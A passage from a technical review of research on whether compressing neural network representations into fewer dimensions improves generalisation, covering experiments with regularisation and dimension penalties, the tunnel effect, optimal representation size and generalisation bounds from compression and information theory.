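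More varied training data made the tunnel much weaker. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the share of new-task accuracy retained at the last hidden layer from 64% to 78%. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 images over more classes also weakened the tunnel. Greater depth strengthened it. One design retained 89% of its new-task accuracy with 11 layers and 69% with 17.

Harun and colleagues judged compression from two-dimensional plots of the representations and did not measure their rank. Their results show when late layers lose useful information about new tasks, but the evidence that this loss varies with the dimension of the representations comes mainly from Masarczyk and colleagues.

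### Tight clusters on training data

Neural collapse is a similarly limited predictor of generalisation. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on the test images. The digit network that Sakamoto and Sato trained for a very long time is a partial exception, because its representations of unseen digits also drew together.

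Adilova and colleagues found that tighter clusters went with higher accuracy when they varied the weight given to classification, but hardly at all when they encouraged or discouraged clustering directly. In the second case, some of the more accurate networks had looser clusters, which fits earlier findings that neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation.

### Sorting the conflicting results

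| Study | Measure | Where measured | Test | What went with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | TwoNN | Last hidden layer of image classifiers | Same task | Lower dimension |
| Yadav, images | Participation ratio | Last hidden layer of image classifiers | Same task | Higher dimension |
| Yadav, text | Participation ratio | Last layer of fine-tuned language models | Same task | Lower dimension |
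| Mordacq and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Representations of self-supervised models | New tasks | Lower dimension |
| Garrido and colleagues | Effective rank | Projector output of self-supervised models | ImageNet and new tasks | Higher rank, within one method |
| Masarczyk and colleagues | Rank | Successive layers of one classifier | New task | Higher rank |

Much of the disagreement between studies tracks the measure they used. For images, the studies that found better generalisation with fewer dimensions used intrinsic dimension, and those that found it with more dimensions used linear measures. Both findings can hold for the same network. With 1,000 classes, tight and equally spaced clusters raise the participation ratio, a linear measure, towards 999, while the intrinsic dimension mostly reflects the variation within each cluster and can stay low. A weaker classifier with more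 scattered classes could have a lower participation ratio and a higher intrinsic dimension.

The number of classes may explain why Yadav's result reversed for text. Two tight clusters span only one direction, and three span two. The participation ratio was 1.27 for the best model and 4.43 for the worst in the two-class task, and 1.89 and 5.21 in the three-class task. In better models, the ratio may therefore approach the number of classes minus one, from above when there are few classes and from below when there are 1,000. The CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation less well, because ten classes should give a ratio near 9 but the most accurate network had only 4.2.

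The choice of layer also matters. RankMe is meant to be calculated from the projector's output, but public collections of models usually contain only the encoder, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the encoder's output instead. Their result was less favourable, but it does not directly contradict the original one, which used a different layer and compared only networks trained with the same method. In a classifier, high-dimensional representations before the tunnel can transfer well, while low-dimensional ones at the end do no harm on the original task.

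The type of test explains the tunnel effect, but it doesn't explain why Mordacq and colleagues disagree with Garrido and colleagues, since both groups tested self-supervised models on new tasks. They may disagree because they used different measures. The best representations may lie on a surface that takes few coordinates to describe but curves through many directions, which would give them a low intrinsic dimension and a high rank.

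In the digit experiment behind the 2019 conjecture, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, but the network had learned without labels, so recognising the ten digits was a new task for it. The self-supervised results are therefore a closer comparison than those from ImageNet classifiers, although the self-supervised networks learned to match altered images rather than to reconstruct their input.

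## What happens when the dimension is changed on purpose

Weight decay can change both a layer's dimension and the network's test accuracy, so a correlation between the two cannot show whether dimension itself matters. To test this, researchers have to change the dimension and keep other things the same. The networks they compare should fit their training data equally well, because a network that has not learned its task will also fail on new data. The layer should keep the same information about the labels, because losing a direction that distinguishes two classes lowers accuracy however many dimensions remain. The comparison network also needs an equally strong penalty of another kind, because many mild penalties reduce overfitting.

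These conditions are hard to meet. Adilova and colleagues could vary clustering enough only by including networks that slightly overfitted or underfitted, so generalisation varied too. The noise that Yadav added raised the dimension but also obscured the classes. Information-bottleneck training does not solve the problem, because it restricts information without necessarily changing the dimension.

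### Stronger regularisation

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, compared ResNet-18 classifiers that all fitted their training images almost perfectly. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many strengths of weight decay and of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. As either kind of regularisation became stronger, the TwoNN dimension of the last hidden layer kept falling, while accuracy on unseen images rose and then fell.

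The problem seems to start in the early layers. The dimension peaked after the first residual block, and this peak fell rapidly once the regularisation became stronger than optimal. Brown and colleagues suggest that the early layers could then no longer extract enough different features. Weight decay and dropout change much besides the dimension, so the experiment can't establish the cause. But it shows that a low last-layer dimension is not enough for good generalisation, even when the network fits its training data.

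Regression networks, which predict numbers instead of classes, give a better idea of where compression becomes harmful. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on simulated robot movements and on images, and compared the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer with that of the targets. For one running robot, the targets were six joint forces with an intrinsic dimension of about 5.3. When the layer's intrinsic dimension was lower than the targets', errors were high on both training and test data. With few examples or noisy targets, the test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal, but with plenty of clean data it kept falling as the layer's dimension rose above that of the targets.

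Suppose the correct outputs fill a two-dimensional region, but the last layer's representations lie on a curve. A smooth output layer maps this curve to another curve, which misses almost all of the region. Only a very steep function, like Jacot's low-rank solutions, could wind the curve close to every target.

An autoencoder is also a regression network whose targets are its inputs. If it compresses handwritten digits far below their intrinsic dimension of about 13, it will probably lose details of their shape, though it may still separate the classes. Dong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they changed the dimension through weight decay, dropout and depth.

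### Penalties that lower the dimension

A more direct method is to penalise the dimension itself. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, added a term to the training loss that equals the average of

‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²,

where a is a layer's activations for one image, b is a learned shift and W is a square matrix. After each training step, they replaced W with an approximation of rank r. The term can then be small only if the activations for all images lie close to one flat r-dimensional slice. The network could also reduce it by shrinking its activations towards zero, so a further term kept their length close to 1. W plays no part in the finished network, and the layer keeps its full width.

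The penalty hardly changed test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 scored 95.4% with or without it, and a ResNet-18 improved from 94.6% to 94.9%. This is a weak test, because the last hidden layer already used only about ten directions without the penalty. The researchers also penalised an earlier layer with 16,384 activations, which was not naturally low-rank. The ResNet-18 then scored 94.5%, so even substantial compression made almost no difference.

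The penalty moved the class information into fewer directions. Sanyal and colleagues took representations of CIFAR-100 images from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, kept only five principal components and trained a new classifier on them. Its accuracy was 72% with the penalty and 48% without it. The compressed networks were also more robust to random noise. When noise affected 40% of the pixels, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 75% with the penalty and 58% without it.

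The results for adversarial noise, which an attacker designs to cause mistakes, are less convincing. One attack with full access to the compressed ResNet-50 left its accuracy at 77%. The same kind of attack reduced the compressed network's accuracy to 21% when it was designed on an ordinary network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well, so the penalty may have made the attack method fail without making the network as robust as the 77% suggests.

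Sanyal and colleagues also tried a narrow linear layer with the same limit on rank. It made the network less robust to attacks than the penalty did, and sometimes less robust than an ordinary network. They suggest that a narrow layer can block useful gradients early in training, before it has learned which directions to keep. Networks with the same limit on dimension can therefore learn differently, depending on whether the architecture or the loss imposes it.

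In the 2026 workshop paper *Learning Compact Representations via Intrinsic Dimension Regularization*, Patel, Bukkapatnam and Batra penalise representations whose dimension is too high or too low. Despite the title, they measure effective rank, which is calculated from singular values, rather than intrinsic dimension. On MNIST, dropout alone gave an accuracy of 96.6% with an effective rank of 39.7, and adding the penalty gave 96.5% with a rank of 12.6. Cutting the effective rank by about two thirds therefore had little effect on accuracy and did not improve generalisation.

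*LDMNet* (2017) reports that a penalty designed for scarce training data significantly outperformed both weight decay and dropout. This comparison is closer to the necessary control, because the other networks were also regularised. But the penalty applies to the dimension of the inputs and features taken together. A smooth function of the input adds no dimensions to this combination, so the method may help by making the features smoother.

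The largest effects come from experiments on grokking, or delayed generalisation. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised the variance outside a layer's d strongest directions,

λ₍d₊₁₎ + λ₍d₊₂₎ + … ,

where the λs are the covariance eigenvalues in descending order. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The network trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs, and the penalty began only after 2,000 steps. Fully connected networks with layers of 128 neurons needed about 362,000 steps to generalise without the penalty and 6,900 with it. In transformers, the penalty only halved the time, from 66,400 steps to 33,000.

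This is good evidence that the penalty affects when these networks generalise, but weaker evidence that low dimension is the reason. Targets of 16 to 64 directions all worked well, and 64 gave the fastest generalisation on average, while targets of 8 or fewer made generalisation slower and less predictable. Removing weak directions may therefore matter more than reaching a low dimension. In the networks without the penalty, the deepest layer's participation ratio had halved by 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but generalisation came only after 250,000 to 500,000, so halving the dimension was not enough. Kazanskii says the results do not establish dimension as the sole cause, and he tested only small artificial tasks.

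### Penalties that raise the dimension

Self-supervised training has the opposite problem, dimensional collapse. Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, point out that a dataset can spread over many directions overall while the points around each image occupy only a few. They estimate the dimension around an image from its 64 nearest neighbours in the training batch:

local dimension = μ / (w − μ),

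where w is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours and μ is the average distance to all of them. If points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, μ is d/(d + 1) times w, and the formula gives d. The training loss then rewards a high average logarithm of the local dimension, so going from 2 to 4 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet without and with this reward. SimCLR trains a network to tell different images apart, BYOL trains it to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and MAE is an autoencoder that reconstructs hidden parts of an image.

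| Method | Accuracy | Effective rank | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.3% → 64.8% | 470 → 530 | 18.8 → 20.0 |
| BYOL | 67.6% → 68.5% | 584 → 594 | 15.9 → 22.3 |
| MAE | 57.0% → 57.6% | 86 → 154 | 25.8 → 29.8 |

The autoencoder's effective rank rose by almost 80%, but its accuracy improved by only 0.6 percentage points. Some gains were larger on new tasks after longer training. For example, with 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, the reward raised SimCLR's accuracy on a set of car photographs from 35.3% to 41.6%. Dimension does not determine accuracy across methods, since MAE had the highest local dimension and the lowest accuracy.

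Mordacq and colleagues linked better models to lower intrinsic dimension. They also found that intrinsic dimension fell during self-supervised training while effective rank rose. These findings seem to conflict with the benefit from raising local dimension, but the two studies used different estimators. Also, 64 neighbours are about 3% of a batch of 2,048 images, and over the distances they span, a curved surface can bend into additional directions. Rewarding higher local dimension may therefore partly increase linear spread, which Mordacq and colleagues also associate with better performance.

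Raising the dimension too far can hurt performance. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) studies world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will change. An earlier method pushed the representations towards a Gaussian distribution across the whole space. *Sub-JEPA* did this only within smaller subspaces, which lowered the effective rank and improved planning in all four test environments. The improvement was largest where the rank fell most, but four environments are weak evidence of a trend.

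A penalty also has to be strong enough to change the dimension. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), an explicit regulariser usually kept the effective rank from collapsing, but it failed in one set-up where the main training objective's push towards collapse was stronger.

### Projecting finished representations

Researchers can also keep the trained network fixed and reduce only the dimension of the input to its final classifier. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) multiplied a trained network's representations by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns, then trained a new linear classifier on the result. Such a projection roughly preserves distances between points if enough dimensions remain.

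| Network and task | Original width | Accuracy | Projected width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 82.4% | 128 | 80.2% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 768 | 94.0% | 64 | 93.3% |
| BERT, relations between sentences | 768 | 83.7% | 64 | 83.6% |

The experiment shows that the trained classifiers don't need most of their width, but it doesn't test whether a lower effective dimension improves generalisation, because random projection reduces the width much more than the effective dimension. For example, if a layer has 2,048 neurons and a participation ratio of 20, projecting it onto 128 random directions lowers the ratio only to about 17.

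Removing directions after training also can't show what compression did during training, because the networks learned at full width. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov argue that the extra width helps training find a good solution and becomes unnecessary afterwards. If the spare directions had been causing errors on new data, removing them should have improved accuracy. The largest improvement was 0.19 percentage points, for BERT with 512 dimensions, and it came from a single random seed.

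### The best size for a representation

A smaller representation leaves a classifier with fewer weights to estimate, but it may lose part of the signal. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) calculate the size that best balances these two effects in a simple model of pretraining.

The model first receives unlabelled inputs with p features. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, where they vary more. Principal component analysis finds the m directions in which this sample varies most and discards the rest. The model then receives n labelled examples, whose labels are a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and fits a linear regression using only the m retained directions. Njaradi and colleagues derive the exact test error in the limit where the number of features and both sample sizes are large.

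Part of the error comes from signal in the discarded directions. Another part comes from estimating m weights from n noisy examples. When m is smaller than n, this second part is proportional to

m / (n − m),

multiplied by the variance of the label noise and the discarded signal. With 200 labelled examples, the fraction is 0.05 for 10 directions, 1 for 100 and 19 for 190. Beyond 200 directions it becomes n / (m − n) and falls again, reaching 0.25 at 1,000. The model can therefore have one good representation size well below the number of labelled examples and another well above it.

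Compression also requires enough unlabelled data to find the right directions. Suppose the main direction has three times the variance of each of the others. With p/4 unlabelled examples or fewer, the strongest direction in the sample gives no information about the true main direction. With p examples, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.5, and with 10p it is 0.93.

The next table applies the formulas to this case, with label noise of variance 1 and squared signal weights that add up to 5. No method can achieve a test error below 1.

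| Unlabelled examples | Labels depend on | Labelled examples | Error with 1 direction | Error with all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The main direction | 2p | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | The main direction | 20p | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| p | The main direction | 2p | 4.75 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Another direction | 2p | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Compression halves the error in the first row. With ten times as many labels, the benefit almost disappears. In the last two rows compression increases the error, because pretraining estimated the main direction only roughly or because the labels depend on a different one. The best size is often intermediate. Njaradi and colleagues find that compression helps over a wider range of sample sizes when the labels are noisier, the main direction is stronger or the task matches that direction better.

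In tests of autoencoders with narrow codes of different sizes, the best code size for linear autoencoders closely followed the theory's predictions. Non-linear autoencoders showed the same pattern except when unlabelled data were scarce. They then tended to memorise their training examples instead of finding the principal components, and larger codes still gave lower errors. When the variance declined gradually across many directions, the boundaries between the regimes moved but the overall pattern remained.

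Language models behaved similarly. Njaradi and colleagues took representations from Pythia at different stages of training, kept the m strongest components and trained a linear probe to recognise positive and negative sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, models with more pretraining benefited from stronger compression. With larger labelled sets, keeping more components improved accuracy. The best number of components was also high with only about 100 sentences, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the strongest components. When they corrupted some training labels, the best number of components fell, as the theory predicts.

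These probe experiments isolate the effect of dimension better than most of the penalties do, because they change only the number of retained components and keep the pretrained network and labelled examples fixed. They show that removing dimensions can itself improve test accuracy, at least for a classifier trained afterwards on few labels.

### When fewer dimensions help

The amount of labelled data explains many of the differences between experiments. Sanyal and colleagues and the random-projection study used large labelled datasets, for which the theory predicts little improvement, and found almost none. Jing and colleagues' low-rank autoencoder helped greatly when only 100 digits had labels, but not when all 60,000 did. The theory applies less directly to networks trained with labels throughout, because the labels then help determine which directions the network keeps.

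Compression does harm when it removes something the task needs. This happened in the regression networks with fewer dimensions than their targets, and it may also explain why very low target dimensions slowed grokking. Different tasks need different numbers of dimensions, so a representation with enough dimensions to recognise digits may have too few to redraw them.

The 2019 digit experiment had fairly favourable conditions. The 60,000 unlabelled images provided about 77 examples per pixel, and the main differences between MNIST images match their classes better than those between most photographs do. Compression could therefore help a classifier that later learned the digits from a few labels. But Njaradi and colleagues chose the size of the representation by varying the code's width or the number of retained components. A layer of constant width would have to reach a suitable dimension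 through training alone, and training can compress too far, as it did in Jing and colleagues' autoencoders with many added layers.

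## What generalisation theorems say about compression

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. In slides for a talk, Arora (2021), in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, gives the typical form:

test loss − training loss ≤ √(C/m) + a small term for sampling error.

Here m is the number of training examples and C is an estimate of the network's complexity, roughly its "true" number of parameters. The inequality holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples.

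Many bounds are too loose to explain generalisation. If C is the number of parameters, a network with 20 million parameters and 50,000 training images has √(C/m) = 20. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound holds even for a network that has memorised its training data and guesses on everything else. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. To explain why a large network generalises, a theorem needs a much smaller C, and the dimension of the network's representations is an obvious candidate.

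### When the representation is fixed

Suppose a given representation turns each image into d numbers, and a linear classifier is then trained on m labelled images. The classifier has about one weight for each number. With more weights it can fit more of the accidental patterns in its training set, and the gap between training and test error is at most roughly √(d/m). With 50,000 images, this limit is 0.014 for 10 dimensions, 0.045 for 100 and 0.1 for 500. A layer of 500 neurons that confines its data to 10 dimensions would therefore lower the limit by a factor of seven.

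The d in this argument is the number of linear dimensions that the data span, and most of the usual measures of dimension measure something else. A closed curve that winds through 100 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a linear classifier can use all 100 directions to fit the labels. A low participation ratio doesn't guarantee a small d either. The layer whose 97 lowest-variance directions hold under 6% of the variance has a participation ratio of 2.3, but a classifier with large enough weights can still use those directions. The argument applies only if the variance in those directions is exactly zero or something keeps the classifier's weights small.

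### When the same examples shape the representation

The larger problem is that the representation must be chosen before anyone sees the m examples. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers learn from the same images and labels as the final classifier, so √(d/m) does not account for anything those layers may have memorised.

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, give an extreme example. An encoder looks up each training image and outputs its label, 0 or 1. This representation has one dimension and carries one bit, and a classifier that reads it makes no training errors. With d = 1 dimension and m = 50,000 training images, √(d/m) is 0.0045. But the lookup doesn't cover new images, so the encoder's output for them can be arbitrary and the test error can be 50%.

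A network can also memorise its training data after compressing it. Jacot's rank-1 solutions do this by placing the training examples at different points on a line and then bending the line through the required outputs. A random projection is enough for the first step, because it sends 50,000 different images to 50,000 different points on a line with probability 1. The later layers then only have to compute a function of one number that matches all 50,000 labels, which is possible whether the labels are correct or random.

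A new image's projection would fall between those of two training images that may look nothing like it, so the prediction would be little better than a guess. The effective dimension of the bottleneck is 1 by every measure, and the random projection doesn't depend on the training data. The √(d/m) argument fails here because the classifier after the bottleneck is not linear. A network with a low-dimensional layer can therefore still purely memorise its training data, so no theorem can guarantee generalisation from the dimension of one hidden layer alone.

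### Smoothness, weight norms and description length

A further condition, such as smoothness, has to exclude functions like the one that bends through 50,000 labels. If the images lie on a line of length 1, neighbouring images are on average 1/50,000 apart, so a function that switches between the labels 0 and 1 from one image to the next needs a slope of about 50,000. A function whose slope never exceeds 10 can switch at most ten times along the line. It has little more freedom than a classifier with ten weights, so it can't fit thousands of random labels.

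Limits on the weights enforce smoothness indirectly, because a network can't stretch a small difference by more than the product of its layers' largest singular values. But this product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers that each stretch a difference by at most a factor of 2 could together stretch it by a factor of 1,024, even if the trained network stretches real data far less. Li and Xu calculated a well-known complexity measure based on weight norms for fully connected networks trained on MNIST and got values above 10¹⁵.

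A third option is to limit the length of the function's description. There are at most 2ᵏ functions that one can describe in k bits, and a standard argument shows that, with 99% probability, the gap in error for all of them is at most

√((k ln 2 + ln 100) / (2m)).

With 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.08 for a function described in 1,000 bits. A function that stores 50,000 random two-class labels needs about 50,000 bits, which raises the limit to 0.59. Guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 0.5, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for such a function.

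Arora uses description length to estimate a different gap, the one that arises when researchers repeatedly adjust their designs to do well on the same test set. He describes the architecture and training of ResNet-34 in 190 words, or about 2,500 bits, for a reader who knows of no discoveries made since the test set appeared. From this length, he estimates that overfitting to the ImageNet test set is below 7 percentage points. The description is short because it gives the training procedure instead of the weights, so the estimate doesn't cover overfitting to the training set.

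Jacot's theory of weight decay supplies the missing smoothness condition through its irregularity term. In a network of L layers, lowering the bottleneck rank by one saves about L in squared weights. But suppose the true function has rank k. Jacot shows that for a rank-1 function that fits N training examples, the irregularity grows as

2(1 − 1/k) ln N.

For k = 2 this is ln N. If we ignore constants, a 10-layer network stops favouring the memorising solution at about 22,000 examples, where ln N reaches 10, and a 20-layer network does so at about 485 million.

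This describes which functions have small weights, but it doesn't bound the test error. It suggests that too low a rank is worse than too high a rank, because a function of higher rank can approximate the true function arbitrarily closely without becoming so steep.

### Bounds from compressing the parameters

Many compression bounds concern compressing the network's weights instead of its representations. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora and three colleagues start from a trained network and look for a much smaller one that behaves almost identically on the training data. If a network with few parameters fits many examples, the simple counting argument applies to it.

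Their method relies on trained networks being surprisingly insensitive to noise. Arora describes an experiment in which the researchers added noise to the output of one layer of VGG-19. The noise was as large as the output itself, but its effect faded through the later layers. Suppose a layer of 500 neurons stretches one direction by 10 and leaves the other 499 unchanged. Data along the stretched direction grow tenfold, while random noise, which spreads over all directions, grows by only about 10%. The noise shrinks relative to the data only if the data lie mainly along directions that the layer amplifies, so the parameter bound depends indirectly on the geometry of the representations.

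To compress a weight matrix A, the researchers draw k matrices M₁, …, Mₖ of random signs before they see the data, and replace A with

Â = (1/k) Σₜ ⟨A, Mₜ⟩ Mₜ,

where ⟨A, Mₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Anyone who has the random matrices needs only the k numbers ⟨A, Mₜ⟩ to rebuild Â. The replacement introduces errors that resemble random noise, and the later layers mostly remove them. The better a layer amplifies real data relative to noise, the smaller k can be.

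This ratio was much higher in networks trained on normal data than in networks trained on corrupted data, as one would expect from a good measure of complexity. But Arora considers the resulting numbers too weak to explain how a network with 20 million parameters generalises from 50,000 images. He thinks a correct explanation must involve the data, the training algorithm or both.

The 2018 bound also covers only the compressed network. The original network could agree with the compressed one on every training image and still behave differently on new images. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to the original network. *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) had already done this in a different way that also takes into account the dimension of the layers.

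Suzuki and colleagues assume that the singular values of each weight matrix fall off quickly. For their strongest result, they also assume that the eigenvalues of each layer's covariance matrix do. The table shows how C changes when the width of every layer doubles and everything else stays the same, if the j-th largest value is proportional to 1/j² in both cases.

| What the bound uses | Growth of C when the width doubles |
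|---|---|
| The number of weights | 4 times |
| The decay of the weights' singular values | 2 times |
| The decay of the covariance eigenvalues as well | 1.5 times |

Low-dimensional representations thus make the bound less sensitive to width, which is close to what the argument from compression requires. But the bound depends on how fast the whole list of eigenvalues declines. A layer whose eigenvalues fall as 1/j² has a participation ratio of at most 2.5, about the same as the layer with 97 equally faint directions, but the faint eigenvalues in that second layer don't decline at all. The theorem therefore applies differently to the two layers. It also assumes the decay and doesn't prove that training produces it.

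Parameter compression has since led to non-vacuous bounds, even for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, for a fixed training set, larger models could be compressed further and had better bounds. It is still unclear why larger models can be compressed so well.

### Bounds from limiting the information

The information-bottleneck theory, whose claims about training remain disputed, led to its own proposed bound. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed that, for a representation T of an input X, the gap is at most about

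√(2^I(X;T) / (2m)).

With 60,000 examples, this formula gives 0.18 for a representation that carries 12 bits and 0.02 for one that carries 6. The lookup encoder is a counterexample, because it carries only one bit and can still be wrong half the time.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a related but far weaker bound for representations fixed in advance. If the representation has an entropy of H bits, the number of examples that suffices to keep the generalisation gap below ε grows as 2^(6H/ε). Some datasets need about 2^((H−1)/ε) examples, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for H = 2 and ε = 0.01.

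The difficulty comes from rare inputs. Suppose one input appears 99% of the time and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 2⁹⁴ others. The entropy is only about one bit because the rare inputs hardly ever appear, but learning about one of them doesn't help with the rest. Real images are different because similar images usually have the same label, but that is an assumption about smoothness, which the number of bits doesn't include.

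Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repair the argument by also counting what the encoder has memorised. If E is the encoder and S the training set, their bound is roughly

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S) + 1) / m),

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, and I(E;S) is the information that the encoder's weights contain about the training set. For the lookup encoder, the first term can be zero, but if the 50,000 labels are random, the second is at least 50,000 bits. The bound is then close to 1 and promises nothing, as it should.

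The bound holds for every layer, so one can choose the layer that gives the smallest value. Deeper layers keep less information about the input, but the encoder then includes more trained weights and can contain more information about the training set. In the networks that Kawaguchi and colleagues measured, information about the input fell with depth, information about the training set rose, and an intermediate layer often gave the smallest bound. Compression in late layers therefore doesn't improve the bound if the increase in information about the training set outweighs it.

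The theorem also accounts for the fact that measured information depends on bin size. The information can be calculated from binned activations, but the bound must then include a penalty for the largest change in the loss that binning could cause. Larger bins reduce the information but increase the penalty, so measuring more coarsely doesn't by itself improve the bound.

A bound too loose to be useful as a number may still contain a quantity that ranks networks correctly. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this on 540 ResNets trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different designs, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. The table shows how well three quantities predicted the gap between test and training loss.

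| Quantity | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input, smallest value in any layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information about the training set, whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Sum of the two, smallest value in any layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sum predicted the gap best, as expected from the theorem. The information about the input alone, averaged over all layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap, almost as high as the sum's. The ResNets have no internal noise, so the researchers had to add some for the analysis. In a second experiment, they trained 216 small networks and held the estimated information about the input roughly constant. The sum then had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap.

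*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* says that limiting information is one way to control the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that, across random starting weights and strengths of weight decay, networks that compressed their input more did worse on validation images in some settings. The direction of this relationship seemed to depend partly on how well the regularised network could solve the task.

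### Counting the directions that the trained network uses

Li and Xu prove the bound that comes closest to linking generalisation to the dimension of hidden layers. For a fully connected network whose layers have widths w₀, w₁, …, w_L, it is roughly

√((1/m) Σₗ (wₗ + wₗ₋₁) · dₗ₋₁),

where dₗ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the activations that enter layer l.

A layer with 500 inputs and 500 neurons has 250,000 weights. If its input uses only 20 directions on the training data, the weights for the other 480 don't affect its output on that data, and 500 × 20 numbers are enough to describe what the layer does there. This accounts for the term wₗ · dₗ₋₁. The other term, wₗ₋₁ · dₗ₋₁, is needed because the 20 directions were learned from the same training examples, so the proof has to cover every set of 20 directions that the network could have learned. The two terms add up to 20,000 for this layer,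 compared with 250,000 weights.

The effective dimension here is neither the participation ratio nor the entropy-based effective rank. Let λₖ be the eigenvalues of the table of activations multiplied by its transpose, increased to allow for how strongly the later layers amplify changes. Let R be the overall size of the weights and ε the precision with which one wants to reproduce the network's output. Then

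d = ½ Σₖ ln(8R²λₖ / (mε²)),

summed over the eigenvalues with R²λₖ ≥ mε²/2. Directions too faint to affect the output at this precision count for nothing, and each of the others adds at least 0.7. A steep function after the bottleneck raises the count, because its layers amplify small changes. The measure therefore contains a smoothness condition as well as a dimension.

Li and Xu call the sum of the terms for all layers, with some small corrections, the Riemannian dimension. It measures how precisely one has to specify the trained network among all possible networks, so it is a kind of description length at limited precision.

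Their main theorem doesn't assume that the features are compressed, but it uses the activations for all possible data, which nobody can observe. A second version uses only the training data but adds the condition that new examples must barely use the directions that the training examples barely use. This is again the gap between fixed and learned representations. A network would violate the condition if its activations lay in a few directions for training images but spread over many others for new images. Li and Xu leave open the question of when ordinary networks satisfy the condition.

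They calculated the measure for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In the fully connected ones, the first two of the nine hidden layers each had 2,048 neurons and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. The last column shows the square root of the ratio of the Riemannian dimension to the number of images in the standard training set (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10).

| Network | Parameters | Gap in error | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension / m) |
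|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 64 neurons | 6.0 million | 2.05 points | 64 million | 33 |
| Fully connected, 4,096 neurons | 115 million | 2.10 points | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.52 points | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 5.76 points | 2.6 million | 7 |

The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, while the number of parameters rises. But all the values in the last column are far above 1, so the bounds are vacuous. In every network tested except the widest fully connected one, the Riemannian dimension is larger than the number of parameters. It is small only compared with the VC dimension, a classical measure that also grows with depth.

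It ranks networks by their generalisation gap with mixed success. Among the ResNets, larger networks mostly had a smaller Riemannian dimension and a smaller gap. Among the fully connected networks, the dimension fell steadily with width, but the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a clear trend. The values are also not guaranteed limits, because Li and Xu estimated the sensitivity of the later layers from the product of their largest singular values. This estimate may not cover all the nearby networks the proof considers.

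However much the late layers compress, the bound improves little, because it adds up all the layers and the early ones hardly compress. In the widest fully connected network, the last six hidden layers had effective ranks of only 12 to 22, out of 4,096 directions. The second hidden layer used about half of its 2,048 directions, and the first used all of its directions. Multiplying each rank by the widths on either side, and leaving out the logarithms, gives a total of which the input and the first two hidden layers make up more than nine tenths.

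The same problem arises when all layers have the same width. In a network of ten layers with 500 neurons each, every direction that all the layers use adds about 10,000 to the sum. With 60,000 training examples, the data would have to occupy fewer than six directions in every layer, including the input, to bring the bound below 1. With 40 such layers, the limit would be one direction.

### Representations learned without labels

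The theory is more favourable to representations learned beforehand from other data. The simple √(d/m) argument then applies, as does a version of the bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues without the term for what the encoder has memorised. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest autoencoders as a possible way around their counterexample, because an encoder trained without labels can't store the labels, but in 2019 they knew of no theory for this case.

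The labelled examples used to train the classifier have to be new to the encoder, even if the encoder was trained without labels. An autoencoder that has memorised its training images may represent them faithfully but give every new image the same code. A classifier trained on those same images could then do well on them and no better than chance on new ones.

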